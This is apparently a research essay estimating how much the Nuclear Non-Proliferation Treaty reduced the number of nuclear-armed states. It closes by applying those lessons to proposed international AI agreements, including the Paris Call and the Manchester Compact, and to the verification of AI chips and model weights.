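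In November 1993 the Ukrainian parliament refused to commit to joining the NPT without compensation and security guarantees. A deal with Russia and the United States in January 1994 gave Ukraine reactor fuel in exchange for the material in the warheads on its territory. Ukraine joined the treaty in November 1994, with security assurances to follow, and still described itself as the owner of the weapons.

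Budjeryn's central finding is that politicians in all three countries had to argue in the NPT's terms. Nobody disputed the countries' right to inherit Soviet conventional weapons. An agreement of May 1992 made them successors to the Soviet Union under START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet missiles and bombers, but it also obliged them to join the NPT as non-nuclear states. Budjeryn argues that their claim to the nuclear weapons would have been much stronger without the NPT. Budjeryn's *The Power of the NPT* (2016), a dissertation on the same three countries, adds that the treaty put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to keep the weapons and made outside pressure look legitimate.

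The different treatment of tanks and warheads is good evidence that the treaty's categories mattered, but the comparison is imperfect. The United States and Russia cared far more about the warheads and would have objected to new nuclear powers even without the treaty. Budjeryn suggests only that, without the treaty, Ukraine's disarmament might have taken longer and required more American effort.

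American pressure also had an unwanted effect. Western delegations arrived in countries with collapsing economies and asked first about the warheads, so some local politicians concluded that the weapons must be valuable, if only as a way to keep Washington's attention.

By Rublee's test, Ukraine's case combines social conformity with material incentives. Sagan reports that Ukrainian officials did not want to be grouped with North Korea, Iran and Iraq, which is a concern about standing. But they also needed Western money, and their continued claim to ownership suggests that nobody had persuaded them that the weapons were illegitimate. Potter concluded in 2010 that the NPT was only a secondary factor in the three decisions, and in 2022 accepted that it had a critical role in framing the debate. These conclusions are compatible, because a treaty can limit what a government can ask for without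 being its main reason to settle.

### Leaders who never wanted a bomb

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Hymans argues that whether a country builds nuclear weapons depends on how its leader sees the nation. Leaders who regard a rival as an irreconcilable enemy feel fear, and leaders who think their own country is at least the rival's equal feel pride. Only the combination, which he calls *oppositional nationalism*, drives a leader to build the bomb. Gorton was the only Australian leader who had both, by this account.

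If such leaders are rare, few states would have built the bomb with or without a treaty. Hymans adds that if the treaty had been decisive, there should have been far more proliferation before it. Proliferation was in fact faster before the treaty. Six states acquired the bomb in the first 25 years of the nuclear age, up to 1970, and only four more have acquired it in the 56 years since. This weakens Hymans's objection, though it does not show that the treaty slowed the pace.

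In a later essay, Hymans accepts that there is a strong norm against proliferation. He notes that it survived India's 1974 test, the exposure of Israel's arsenal in 1986 and the later tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea. He attributes the norm to the weapon itself, which he considers too destructive for almost any military purpose, and says that states trying to build one have increasingly looked "paranoid and power-mad." But the bomb was just as destructive in 1955, when France funded its prototype. If opinion of new nuclear powers has changed since then, the weapon's destructiveness can't explain the change, so something else must, possibly the treaty.

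Another possible cause of restraint, which predates the treaty, is the 1961 UN resolution that called for a nonproliferation agreement. Müller and Schmidt, whose work Potter summarises, found that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities fell after 1960, and they partly attribute this to the resolution. They argue that states that became independent after it saw being non-nuclear as part of being a good member of the international community.

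Decolonisation could have produced much of that fall without any norm. In an invented example, 10 of 80 states, or 12.5 per cent, have nuclear weapons activities. Adding 50 new states that are too poor to build a bomb lowers the share to 7.7 per cent, although no government has changed its policy. The programmes that older states ended are better evidence of a norm, but those states also had other reasons to stop, as Sweden did.

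### Coalitions that live by trade

In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Solingen contrasts coalitions that depend on foreign trade and investment with those that depend on protected industries, the military and hostility to foreigners. The second group has less to lose from a weapons programme and may gain from one.

Argentina and Brazil fit the domestic politics explanation well. In 1982 Argentina lost a war to Britain, a nuclear power. Under the security model, that defeat should have made Argentina want a bomb more. Yet both countries moved from competition to cooperation in the 1980s, and in 1990 they jointly renounced nuclear weapons. Sagan, drawing on Solingen, credits new civilian governments whose supporters included banks and exporting firms. NPT membership cannot have been the cause, because neither country had joined yet.

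Potter finds that Solingen's theory fits Ukraine best of the three former Soviet republics. Ukraine's leaders saw economic collapse as a graver threat than invasion and knew that their nuclear policy affected access to foreign capital. The theory fits Belarus least well, since Shushkevich's low opinion of nuclear weapons had little to do with trade.

The treaty matters more in this theory than it first appears to. A trading coalition avoids the bomb because its trading partners would object, and a breach of the treaty can help those partners act together, as it probably did over Iran. Sagan thinks Western threats to withhold aid from Ukraine were more believable for the same reason. In that case, trade supplied the motive for restraint, and the treaty increased the expected loss from going nuclear.

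### Helping the opponents of a bomb

The treaty can also affect who wins arguments inside a government. Sagan suggests that its negotiations and review conferences give officials in foreign and defence ministries a personal stake in it. Inspections make it harder for a country's nuclear scientists to pursue a weapon on their own initiative. Campaign groups can also accuse a government of breaking its word.

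Ukraine provides some evidence of this. After the 1990 declaration, those who wanted to keep the arsenal had to explain why the country should go back on a public commitment. Even many hawks asked only to keep the weapons until Ukraine found another source of security. McMahon had used Australia's signature in a similar way against the Jervis Bay reactor.

If the treaty works this way, it should work best where opponents can speak and governments can lose elections. The record fits this, since all nine members that Kaplow counts as having had weapons programmes were under authoritarian rule at the time, including South Korea and Taiwan. India and Israel, both outside the treaty, were democracies when they built the bomb. But the comparison is far from conclusive, because many democratic members were also American allies, rich from trade, or both.

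Potter reports Bleek's related finding that signing the treaty did not affect whether states started weapons programmes but made them less likely to finish. If the treaty had changed what governments wanted, fewer members should have started. Bleek's result fits better with the view that the treaty gives opponents, inspectors and foreign governments more ways to stop a programme. But Fuhrmann and Lupu found that members were less likely to pursue weapons, so the evidence is mixed.

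### What the public thinks

A deep norm should also appear in public opinion, but the evidence that it did is poor. Sagan cites polls in which support for a Ukrainian nuclear arsenal rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993, while the government was publicly committed to disarming. In India in 1974, nine in ten of the literate adults who had heard of the nuclear test said they were proud of it. India had not promised to abstain, but the result suggests that the treaty, then six years old, had done little to make the bomb shameful there.

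South Korea is a harder test, because it has belonged to the treaty since 1975. The Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, found in 2025 that 76 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. After half a century of membership, most of the public evidently does not regard a South Korean bomb as illegitimate.

Much of that support is conditional. In a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, a government research body, about 60 per cent favoured a South Korean bomb, but fewer than 40 per cent did when the questions mentioned consequences such as sanctions or the end of the American alliance. This looks like fear of punishment (P in the earlier formula) rather than persuasion.

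South Korean experts are much less keen on a national bomb than voters are. When CSIS surveyed officials, scholars and other specialists for a report published in 2024, only 34 per cent supported one. They may have absorbed the non-proliferation norm through their work, as Sagan and Rublee would expect, or they may know more about the drawbacks.

A survey experiment could help separate the effect of a norm against breaking the NPT from the fear of sanctions. Researchers could ask three random groups whether they want a bomb, after telling the second group that building one would break the NPT and the third that it would bring sanctions. Lower support in the second group would not by itself prove a norm, because respondents might assume that breaking the treaty would bring sanctions. To rule this out, researchers would have to tell that group that no penalty would follow, and respondents would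 have to believe them.

Research on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons suggests that norms influence some governments but not others. *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* (2023) measures the pressure on each state by the share of its regional partners that had signed or acceded before the treaty took effect. States under more pressure were significantly more likely to commit, but this effect appeared only among those that had already made nonproliferation commitments and had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear umbrella.

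Neighbours may also join the same treaty because they have similar interests, which could explain some of the apparent pressure between them. A ban on all nuclear weapons would require an American ally to give up the US nuclear umbrella, whereas the NPT lets it keep that protection. The NPT norm is therefore easier for South Korea and Japan to accept, at least while their governments trust the United States.

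## How many nuclear-armed states there would be without the treaty

Defenders of the NPT often compare today's nine nuclear-armed states with the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963, and credit the treaty with much of the difference. The comparison is valid only if Kennedy's figure is a good estimate of how many nuclear-armed states there would have been without the treaty.

### Kennedy's figure and the estimates behind it

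When a reporter asked in 1963 whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests, Kennedy said he feared that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, Kennedy 1963). He then spoke of a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a survey of sixty years of forecasts, takes this to mean 15 to 25 new nuclear states, but Kennedy's figures included the existing four. His warning also applied only if the test-ban talks failed, and governments agreed on a partial ban that summer.

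In *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, Lavoy (2004) traces the warning to a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had sent Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara named eight states that might get the bomb within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He also rated how soon various countries could test a bomb and how much they wanted one.

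| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 0–1 | High |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high |
| Egypt | More than 10 | Moderate to high |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low |

Of the countries assessed, only China and Israel had both a strong motivation and an early estimated date for getting the bomb, and they were the only two that had it by 1970. Kennedy's public warning left out the assessment of each country's motivation.

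In June 1963 the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) also listed eight states able to build a bomb within ten years. Lavoy, who saw a version with the names blacked out, presumed they were McNamara's eight. The fuller text lists Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa. American intelligence thought only China had started a programme and Israel probably would. It expected no "widespread proliferation" within ten years, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005). The forecast was very good, since China and Israel were the only new nuclear-armed states by June 1973. India tested its device 11 months later.

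The estimate also explains why states were holding back five years before there was a treaty to sign. Every Canadian party opposed a national bomb. Italian voters had moved to the left, and the Japanese were deeply reluctant to build one. India was unlikely to start a weapons program while Nehru was in power. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and would have faced opposition at home and from its allies. The estimate warned, however, that the number of nuclear states could rise quickly if these restraints failed. It also predicted that an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons would inhibit even states that did not sign it, and would help domestic opponents of a bomb where they already existed.

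### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts for the years before the treaty existed contained large errors, which the treaty cannot explain. In 1957 American intelligence judged that up to ten countries had the potential to produce nuclear weapons. Potter quotes its prediction that Sweden was "likely to produce its first weapons in about 1961". A State Department report from the same year, described by the Wilson Center, predicted that France, Sweden and West Germany would have nuclear weapons within ten years, but only France did.

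These forecasts relied heavily on what countries could build. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Production in Fourth Countries* (1957) estimated that Canada could make a weapon within a year of deciding to, but Canada never decided to. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey claimed that no country able to build a bomb had yet refrained from building one. Leonard Beaton and John Maddox replied two years later that India, Sweden, Israel and Canada were all refraining, and predicted that they would continue to. The prediction was right about Sweden and Canada but wrong about India and Israel.

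Yusuf lists the candidates in several forecasts, which makes it possible to check how many of them ever built a bomb.

| Forecast | Candidates | Later built a bomb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 | France, China, India |
| McNamara, 1963 | 8 | China, Israel, India, South Africa |
| CIA, 1963 | 8 | China, Israel, India |
| Beaton, 1966, for the years 1975–85 | 8 | Pakistan, South Africa |
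| CIA, 1975 | 10 | Pakistan, South Africa |

At least half the candidates on every list, including the lists drawn up before the treaty, never built a bomb. Yusuf finds that forecasters were usually too pessimistic, and independent experts more so than intelligence agencies, although every state that built a bomb had been on at least one list.

Kennedy feared six new nuclear powers between 1963 and 1970, and two appeared. If his figures for later in the 1970s were also three times too high, the 11 to 21 new powers he feared become four to seven, for a total of eight to eleven. The actual total in 1979 was seven, or eight with India, which had tested a device but had no usable weapon. The treaty and everything else that changed after 1970 would then account for a difference of zero to four states. This crude correction rests on a single comparison, so it is weak evidence of how many nuclear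 states there would have been without the treaty, but it is enough to show that 25 is a bad benchmark.

The CIA's 1975 list is the most relevant to the treaty, because by then some of the candidates had joined and others had not. Taiwan, South Korea, Iran and Libya were members, while Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Spain were not. Only Pakistan and South Africa went on to build a bomb. This is weak evidence that the treaty restrained its members, because two countries picked at random from the ten would both be non-members one time in three.

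The political scientist John Mueller, in *Atomic Obsession*, calls proliferation "slow and substantially inconsequential" and attempts to control it a "modest success". He argues that nuclear weapons have limited appeal and value, which would explain why so many countries able to build them have not. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and policymakers have long shared a "proliferation paradigm", a common view of the nuclear past and future. If so, a dozen gloomy forecasts may provide little more evidence than one, because they rest on the same view.

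A good reply to Mueller is that a warning can prevent what it predicts. Lavoy says that nonproliferation became a top American priority under President Johnson and that the spread of the bomb slowed as a result. This could explain errors in forecasts made after 1964. It explains errors in the 1957 and 1960 forecasts less well, although Washington was already offering its allies protection and a share in its nuclear arrangements.

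### When new programmes became rarer

The dates when states began weapons programmes provide a check that does not depend on forecasts. The list below uses a broad definition and includes doubtful cases such as Sweden, Argentina and Brazil. Bleek counts only 16 states that launched programmes, five fewer than the list includes.

| Decade | Began a weapons programme | Acquired a first weapon |
| --- | --- | --- |
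| 1940s | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | United States, Soviet Union |
| 1950s | France, China, Israel, Sweden, Yugoslavia | Britain |
| 1960s | Taiwan | France, China, Israel |
| 1970s | India, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Iraq, Libya, Argentina, Brazil | South Africa |
| 1980s | North Korea, Iran, Romania | India, Pakistan |
| 1990s | None | None |
| 2000s | Syria | North Korea |
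| Since 2010 | None known | None |

More states began nuclear weapons programmes in the treaty's first decade than in any other. Five of those eight states were outside the treaty, and South Korea had not yet ratified it when its programme started. The number of new programmes fell around 1980, after the United States had passed its sanctions laws and the main exporters had begun to coordinate. An American intelligence review of 1985, which Lavoy summarises, concluded that developing countries had weaker incentives to build a bomb than analysts had once thought. It also found that the costs of building one had risen over the previous decade, and that the nonproliferation regime had become a strong force because the superpowers led it together.

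The peak in the 1970s depends partly on disputed dates. Lavoy dates the start of India's covert bomb programme to before 1956, while Jo and Gartzke count its lasting programme from 1972. Moving India to the 1950s and dropping Argentina and Brazil, which may have wanted only technological independence, leaves six programme starts in the 1950s and five in the 1970s, still with no drop at 1970.

No Western European state began a programme of its own after the 1950s, and by January 1966 American intelligence had removed every developed country from its list of leading suspects, according to Yusuf. The treaty opened for signature two and a half years later. In Müller and Schmidt's count, the share of states with any nuclear weapons activity also starts to fall from 1960. So for rich countries the decline mostly came before the treaty, and for poorer ones it came about ten years after. This timing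 is not obvious evidence that the treaty caused the decline, but it doesn't rule out an effect, because governments could have acted in anticipation of a treaty, and inspections and export controls took years to build.

### A worked estimate

Fuhrmann and Lupu's matched comparison offers another way to get a number. For a threatened, capable state, it put the yearly chance of pursuit at 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. Take 20 such states over 30 years, or 600 country-years:

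Outside the treaty: 600 × 0.0665 = 39.9 years of pursuit

Inside the treaty: 600 × 0.0114 = 6.8 years of pursuit

The figures of 40 and seven count the years that states spent pursuing nuclear weapons, not separate programmes, so a programme that lasts ten years adds ten to the total. If every programme lasted ten years, there would be about four outside the treaty and 0.7 inside it, and the treaty would have prevented about 3.3.

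Many programmes fail, so 3.3 programmes would produce fewer than 3.3 nuclear-armed states. By Hymans's count, ten of 17 programmes succeeded, but only three of the ten that began in 1970 or later. A success rate of 40 per cent gives 1.3 extra nuclear-armed states. In general:

Extra nuclear states = N × T × (p_out − p_in) × s / L

N is the number of threatened and capable states, T the number of years, L the length of a programme and s the success rate. The two probabilities are the yearly chances for states outside and inside the treaty. The low case below uses the weaker effect that Fuhrmann and Lupu found with Jo and Gartzke's record of programmes. That effect puts the yearly chance inside the treaty at 2.7 per cent.

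| | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threatened, capable states | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Yearly chance of pursuit outside | 6.65% | 6.65% | 6.65% |
| Yearly chance of pursuit inside | 2.7% | 1.14% | 1.14% |
| Years of pursuit prevented in 30 years | 12 | 33 | 50 |
| Length of a programme | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Programmes prevented | 0.8 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Success rate | 30% | 40% | 60% |
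| Extra nuclear-armed states | 0.2 | 1.3 | 6 |

The high and low cases each need several assumptions to push the result in the same direction, so the true number is probably nearer the middle if the statistical estimate is sound. The central figure rises to about 2.5 if the calculation covers the 56 years since 1970. It rises to 3.3 over 30 years if the calculation uses Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures for having a weapons programme, which are 15 per cent outside the treaty and 1.42 per cent inside it.

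If hidden differences between members and non-members explain the whole statistical result, the estimated number of additional nuclear-armed states without the treaty is zero in every column. However, the calculation leaves out any restraint the treaty produced by reassuring all states at once.

### Chain reactions

One extra nuclear state might lead to others. After China's test, Gilpatric's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation told President Johnson that an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably set off a "chain reaction" in countries such as Pakistan, Israel and Egypt, and that Germany and other European states might then follow. The committee thought the process could begin within months.

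If each new nuclear-armed state prompts k others on average, and those prompt k more each, an initial n extra states become:

n / (1 − k)

With n at 1.3, the total is about two if k is one third and about four if k is two thirds. If k is 1 or more, the bomb keeps spreading until no capable states are left to react.

Six states have acquired the bomb since 1964: China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. China's bomb helped to prompt India's, and India's prompted Pakistan's. The others have not yet led a rival to succeed, so k comes to two in six, or one third. (That is generous to the sceptics of chain reactions, since it ignores failed attempts. Taiwan's military also drew up its plans in response to China's test.)

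American analysts did well at predicting the two links that formed, India and Pakistan. A 1964 estimate gave India a "better than even" chance of building a bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *New Release Reports Country-by-Country Nuclear Capabilities* (2012), and analysts in those years thought Pakistan would probably follow India with Chinese help. Predictions of longer chains have a poor record. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt sketched five, including one from Japan through the Philippines, Indonesia and Australia to West Germany, Italy and Spain, and another from Argentina and Brazil to Chile and Venezuela. None of those 11 countries has built a bomb.

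But the treaty existed for all but the first few years of this record. The committee wanted "strong pressure" on India, Japan, Germany, Israel, Egypt and Sweden to join a nonproliferation agreement, and argued that measures against particular countries were unlikely to work without a broad prohibition to support them. If the committee was right, k would be higher without the treaty. Only the years between China's test and the treaty could show this directly, and there are too few of them. Japan and Australia studied their options in those years without starting a programme, which is evidence against a chain reaction within months but is only weak evidence about one that takes twenty years.

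### The likeliest extra nuclear powers

A country-by-country estimate is rougher, but it shows where the treaty could have mattered. The percentages below are guesses at the chance that each state would have nuclear weapons today if there had been no NPT but American alliances, American sanctions laws and the IAEA had still existed.

| State | What best explains its restraint | Chance of a bomb without the treaty |
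| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Spain | Little lasting wish for one | 2% each |
| West Germany | American pressure and protection | 10% |
| Italy | American protection, dependence on suppliers | 5% |
| Japan | Public reluctance, American protection | 10% |
| Sweden | Domestic opposition and cost, helped by German restraint | 15% |
| South Korea | American threats | 10% |
| Taiwan | American threats | 5% |
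| Egypt | Defeat in war, foreign refusals, then peace with Israel | 10% |
| Argentina, Brazil | No serious threat, new civilian governments | 2% each |
| South Africa | The end of its security threat and a coming change of power | 5% |
| Iraq | War and bad management | 10% |
| Libya, Syria | Weak industry and a negotiated surrender; an Israeli air raid | 2% each |
| Iran | Sanctions, inspections and attacks | 30% |
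| Romania, Yugoslavia | Revolution; cancellation | 2% each |
| Ukraine | Western and Russian pressure, and launch control in Moscow | 10% |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan | No wish for one; trade and Russian protection | 2% each |

For most of these states, factors other than the treaty are enough to explain their restraint, as Scheinman found. Sweden's figure is higher than its domestic politics alone would justify because its choice depended on what other states did. The CIA wrote in 1963 that Sweden's decision would probably depend on how far nuclear weapons had spread and what that meant for Swedish neutrality. A treaty that kept West Germany non-nuclear, publicly and under inspection, could have helped settle that decision.

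Iran gets the highest figure because, without the treaty, it would have had no general duty to declare its enrichment plants, and Russia and China would have had less reason to vote for sanctions. The figure is not higher because the United States and Israel could still have sabotaged or bombed the plants.

Egypt had a strong motive to build a bomb, but the CIA judged in 1963 that it had no prospect of doing so by itself within ten years. The treaty played no part in the closure of Egypt's programme. It may have mattered later, when Egypt was richer, had its own scientists and had pledged not to build a bomb, while neighbouring Israel had an undeclared nuclear arsenal.

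The guesses add up to 1.4 extra nuclear-armed states. Halving them all gives 0.7, and doubling them gives nearly three. The statistical estimate of 1.3 is close to 1.4 but adds little support, because guesswork went into both. Removing American guarantees and threats as well would raise the figures for West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan much more than removing the treaty did.

These chances also depend on one another, so the risk may be spread less evenly than an average suggests. A West German bomb would have made Swedish and Italian ones more likely, and a Japanese bomb might have done the same in South Korea and Taiwan. An average of 1.4 additional nuclear-armed states could mean an 80 per cent chance of none today and a 20 per cent chance of seven. Together the two methods suggest an average of ten to twelve nuclear-armed states without the treaty, compared with nine with it,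 and a small chance of a number close to what Kennedy feared.

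## What the evidence implies for international AI agreements

If the NPT has kept the number of nuclear-armed states one to three lower than it would otherwise be, its effect is modest but valuable. Governments, companies and researchers now propose international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), and several authors have looked to nuclear history for guidance. How much of that history applies depends mainly on whom an AI agreement would restrain.

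### Limiting spread and limiting the leaders

Almost everything researchers have measured about the NPT concerns states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states promised only to negotiate towards disarmament, and all five are still armed 56 years after the treaty entered into force. The statistical studies do not estimate whether the treaty led those five to build fewer weapons.

An AI agreement that limits spread would keep a dangerous capability, such as expert help with making a biological weapon, from governments, companies and criminals that lack it. An agreement that limits the leaders would require the most advanced developers to slow down or to accept outside control over what they build next. The NPT is useful evidence about limits on spread but much weaker evidence about limits on leaders, because it required so little of the states that already had nuclear weapons.

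Most governments that joined the NPT renounced nuclear weapons they neither had nor wanted. The leading AI developers already have their systems and are competing to improve them. American-Soviet arms control is a closer precedent for restraining them, though some of its agreements, such as SALT II, let both sides build roughly what they had planned.

Writers on AI have drawn different lessons from the nuclear record. Matthijs Maas found some encouragement in it in a 2019 article on military AI. He argued that international norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can help start arms control. Both lessons come largely from efforts to stop new states from getting the bomb.

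The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, has drafted a far more demanding treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building such AI. It says its numerical limits "should still be treated only as guesses" and suggests settling such details outside the main text, as states did when they negotiated NPT inspections with the IAEA. This approach is sensible, but North Korea took more than six years to conclude its inspection agreement and separated plutonium in the meantime.

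### The proposals of late 2026

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists the compact's four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The British government's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

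On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the framework meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks. He also named nuclear energy among the technologies people trust because their makers are held to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). That comparison is with power-station safety rules, which have a different purpose from the NPT.

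Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has a more detailed plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei opposes a pause and wants to keep restricting exports to China.

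| Proposal | Main demand | Whom it would mostly restrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manchester Compact | Human control, disclosure and independent checks | Leading developers |
| UN framework | Common baselines and independent oversight | Leading developers |
| Amodei's domestic rules | Embedded evaluators and limits on pace | Leading developers |
| Amodei's export controls | No advanced chips for China | A rival that is behind |
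| Draft superintelligence agreement | Nobody builds superintelligence | Leaders first, then everyone else |

Of the proposals, only the export controls are mainly a way to limit spread, and they are not an agreement because China has not consented to them. The NPT's estimated effect on would-be nuclear states is therefore a poor guide to what the other proposals would achieve.

### What signing the Paris Call changed

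On 9 November 2026 six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits the company Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta appear on neither list.

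The signers already differed from at least some non-signers. Executives linked to Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, while the head of Meta wanted to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Anthropic had also promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. If it still has them next year and Meta does not, the Paris Call will not be the reason for the difference. The selection formula for the NPT applies here unchanged.

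The Paris Call is a less extreme case of self-selection than the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has signed. The Call could in principle restrain OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most advanced AI models.

The text of the Paris Call limits how much it can do. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way that fits their existing practices. A promise to continue existing practice has almost no depth, in Downs et al.'s sense of the word. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks teeth. The NPT has no penalties either, but governments could attach penalties to it because its promise was clear enough to tell whether a state had broken it.

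Other parts of the Paris Call would be easier to test. The signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. If signers do these things and had not already planned to, the declaration will have changed their behavior, though perhaps not the level of risk.

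### What inspectors could count

The IAEA's system works because plutonium and enriched uranium are physical materials that inspectors can weigh. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) identifies significant similarities in AI, where inspectors would also have to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and track items with both civilian and military uses across a whole country. Baker thought that enough preparation could make the difficulties no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed. He also warned that states were less willing to accept costly inspections for AI because they gave its dangers a lower priority.

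*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm, and that there is no equivalent way to detect a harmful outcome from AI in advance. Researchers are trying to infer a model's intentions from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

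The disagreement is partly about what to verify. Baker's case is strongest for hardware, while the later paper's objection applies best to model behavior. An agreement on how much computing a developer uses should therefore be easier to check than one requiring its models to be safe.

Inspectors could account for AI chips much as they account for plutonium:

Missing chips = opening stock + chips made or bought − chips sold or scrapped − closing stock

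To use invented figures, suppose a country has a million chips and inspectors can count them to within 1 per cent. Then 10,000 could disappear within the margin of error. If training a forbidden model takes 20,000 chips, that is only half of what a cheat needs. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the number of chips needed halves every year, it falls to 2,500 after three years, and the missing 10,000 would be enough for four such projects. Limits on computing would therefore need regular revision, unlike the IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium, which doesn't shrink like this.

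Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and cooling. From outside, though, a data centre used to train a forbidden model can look much like one used to answer customers' questions. A developer can also rent computing in another country. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei, in his September essay, asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on China's remote access to data centres abroad.

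Material accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because some of the stock is missing. It cannot protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, and no agreement can recall them afterward. A strict counterpart to the NPT's ban on transferring weapons would forbid publishing the weights of dangerous models. The Paris Call endorses the benefits of open weights and only acknowledges the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards.

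Better training methods are even harder to control, because they are ideas that researchers can take from one company to another. The nearest nuclear equivalent is knowledge of how to build a centrifuge, which Kemp found nearly every state could develop without foreign help.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections can endanger the state that accepts them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough monitoring to expose cheating, but the same monitoring may reveal weaknesses that a rival can exploit. If any monitoring that would expose cheating would also reveal too much, no deal is possible, even when both sides would save money by disarming.

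"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" tests its argument on three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. After 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown its military weaknesses, while France refused to trust Germany without them. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

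Their model includes a condition for a deal without inspectors, in which one state watches the other only through its own intelligence. In slightly simplified notation, the deal can hold if:

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other party notices work that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal saves for both parties, G is what a successful cheat gains compared with being punished, k is the cost of the work, and δ is how much the next period counts relative to this one. The left side is what a cheat stands to lose, and the right side is what it stands to gain.

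This example uses invented values of 0.9 for δ, 100 for S, 300 for G and 2 for k. If secret work has a 5 per cent chance of success in each period, the deal holds as long as the other side would notice cheating at least 8 per cent of the time. If the chance of success rises to 15 per cent, the other side must notice cheating at least 33 per cent of the time. The faster AI can advance in secret, the better the monitoring has to be, and beyond some speed satellites and spies will not be enough.

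The next step would be to send inspectors. Amodei's embedded evaluators would see how a company trains its models, which is what a rival would most like to know. An IAEA inspector who weighs plutonium learns much less about how to build a bomb, yet West German companies still feared for their trade secrets. An American company may accept evaluators from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, but it is hard to imagine China admitting an American team on the same terms, or the United States admitting a Chinese one.

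If Coe and Vaynman are right, an agreement between the two countries would most plausibly begin with activities each can already observe, such as building very large data centres. Baker suggests developing inspection tools that confirm how a developer uses its chips without exposing anything else, which would weaken the trade-off.

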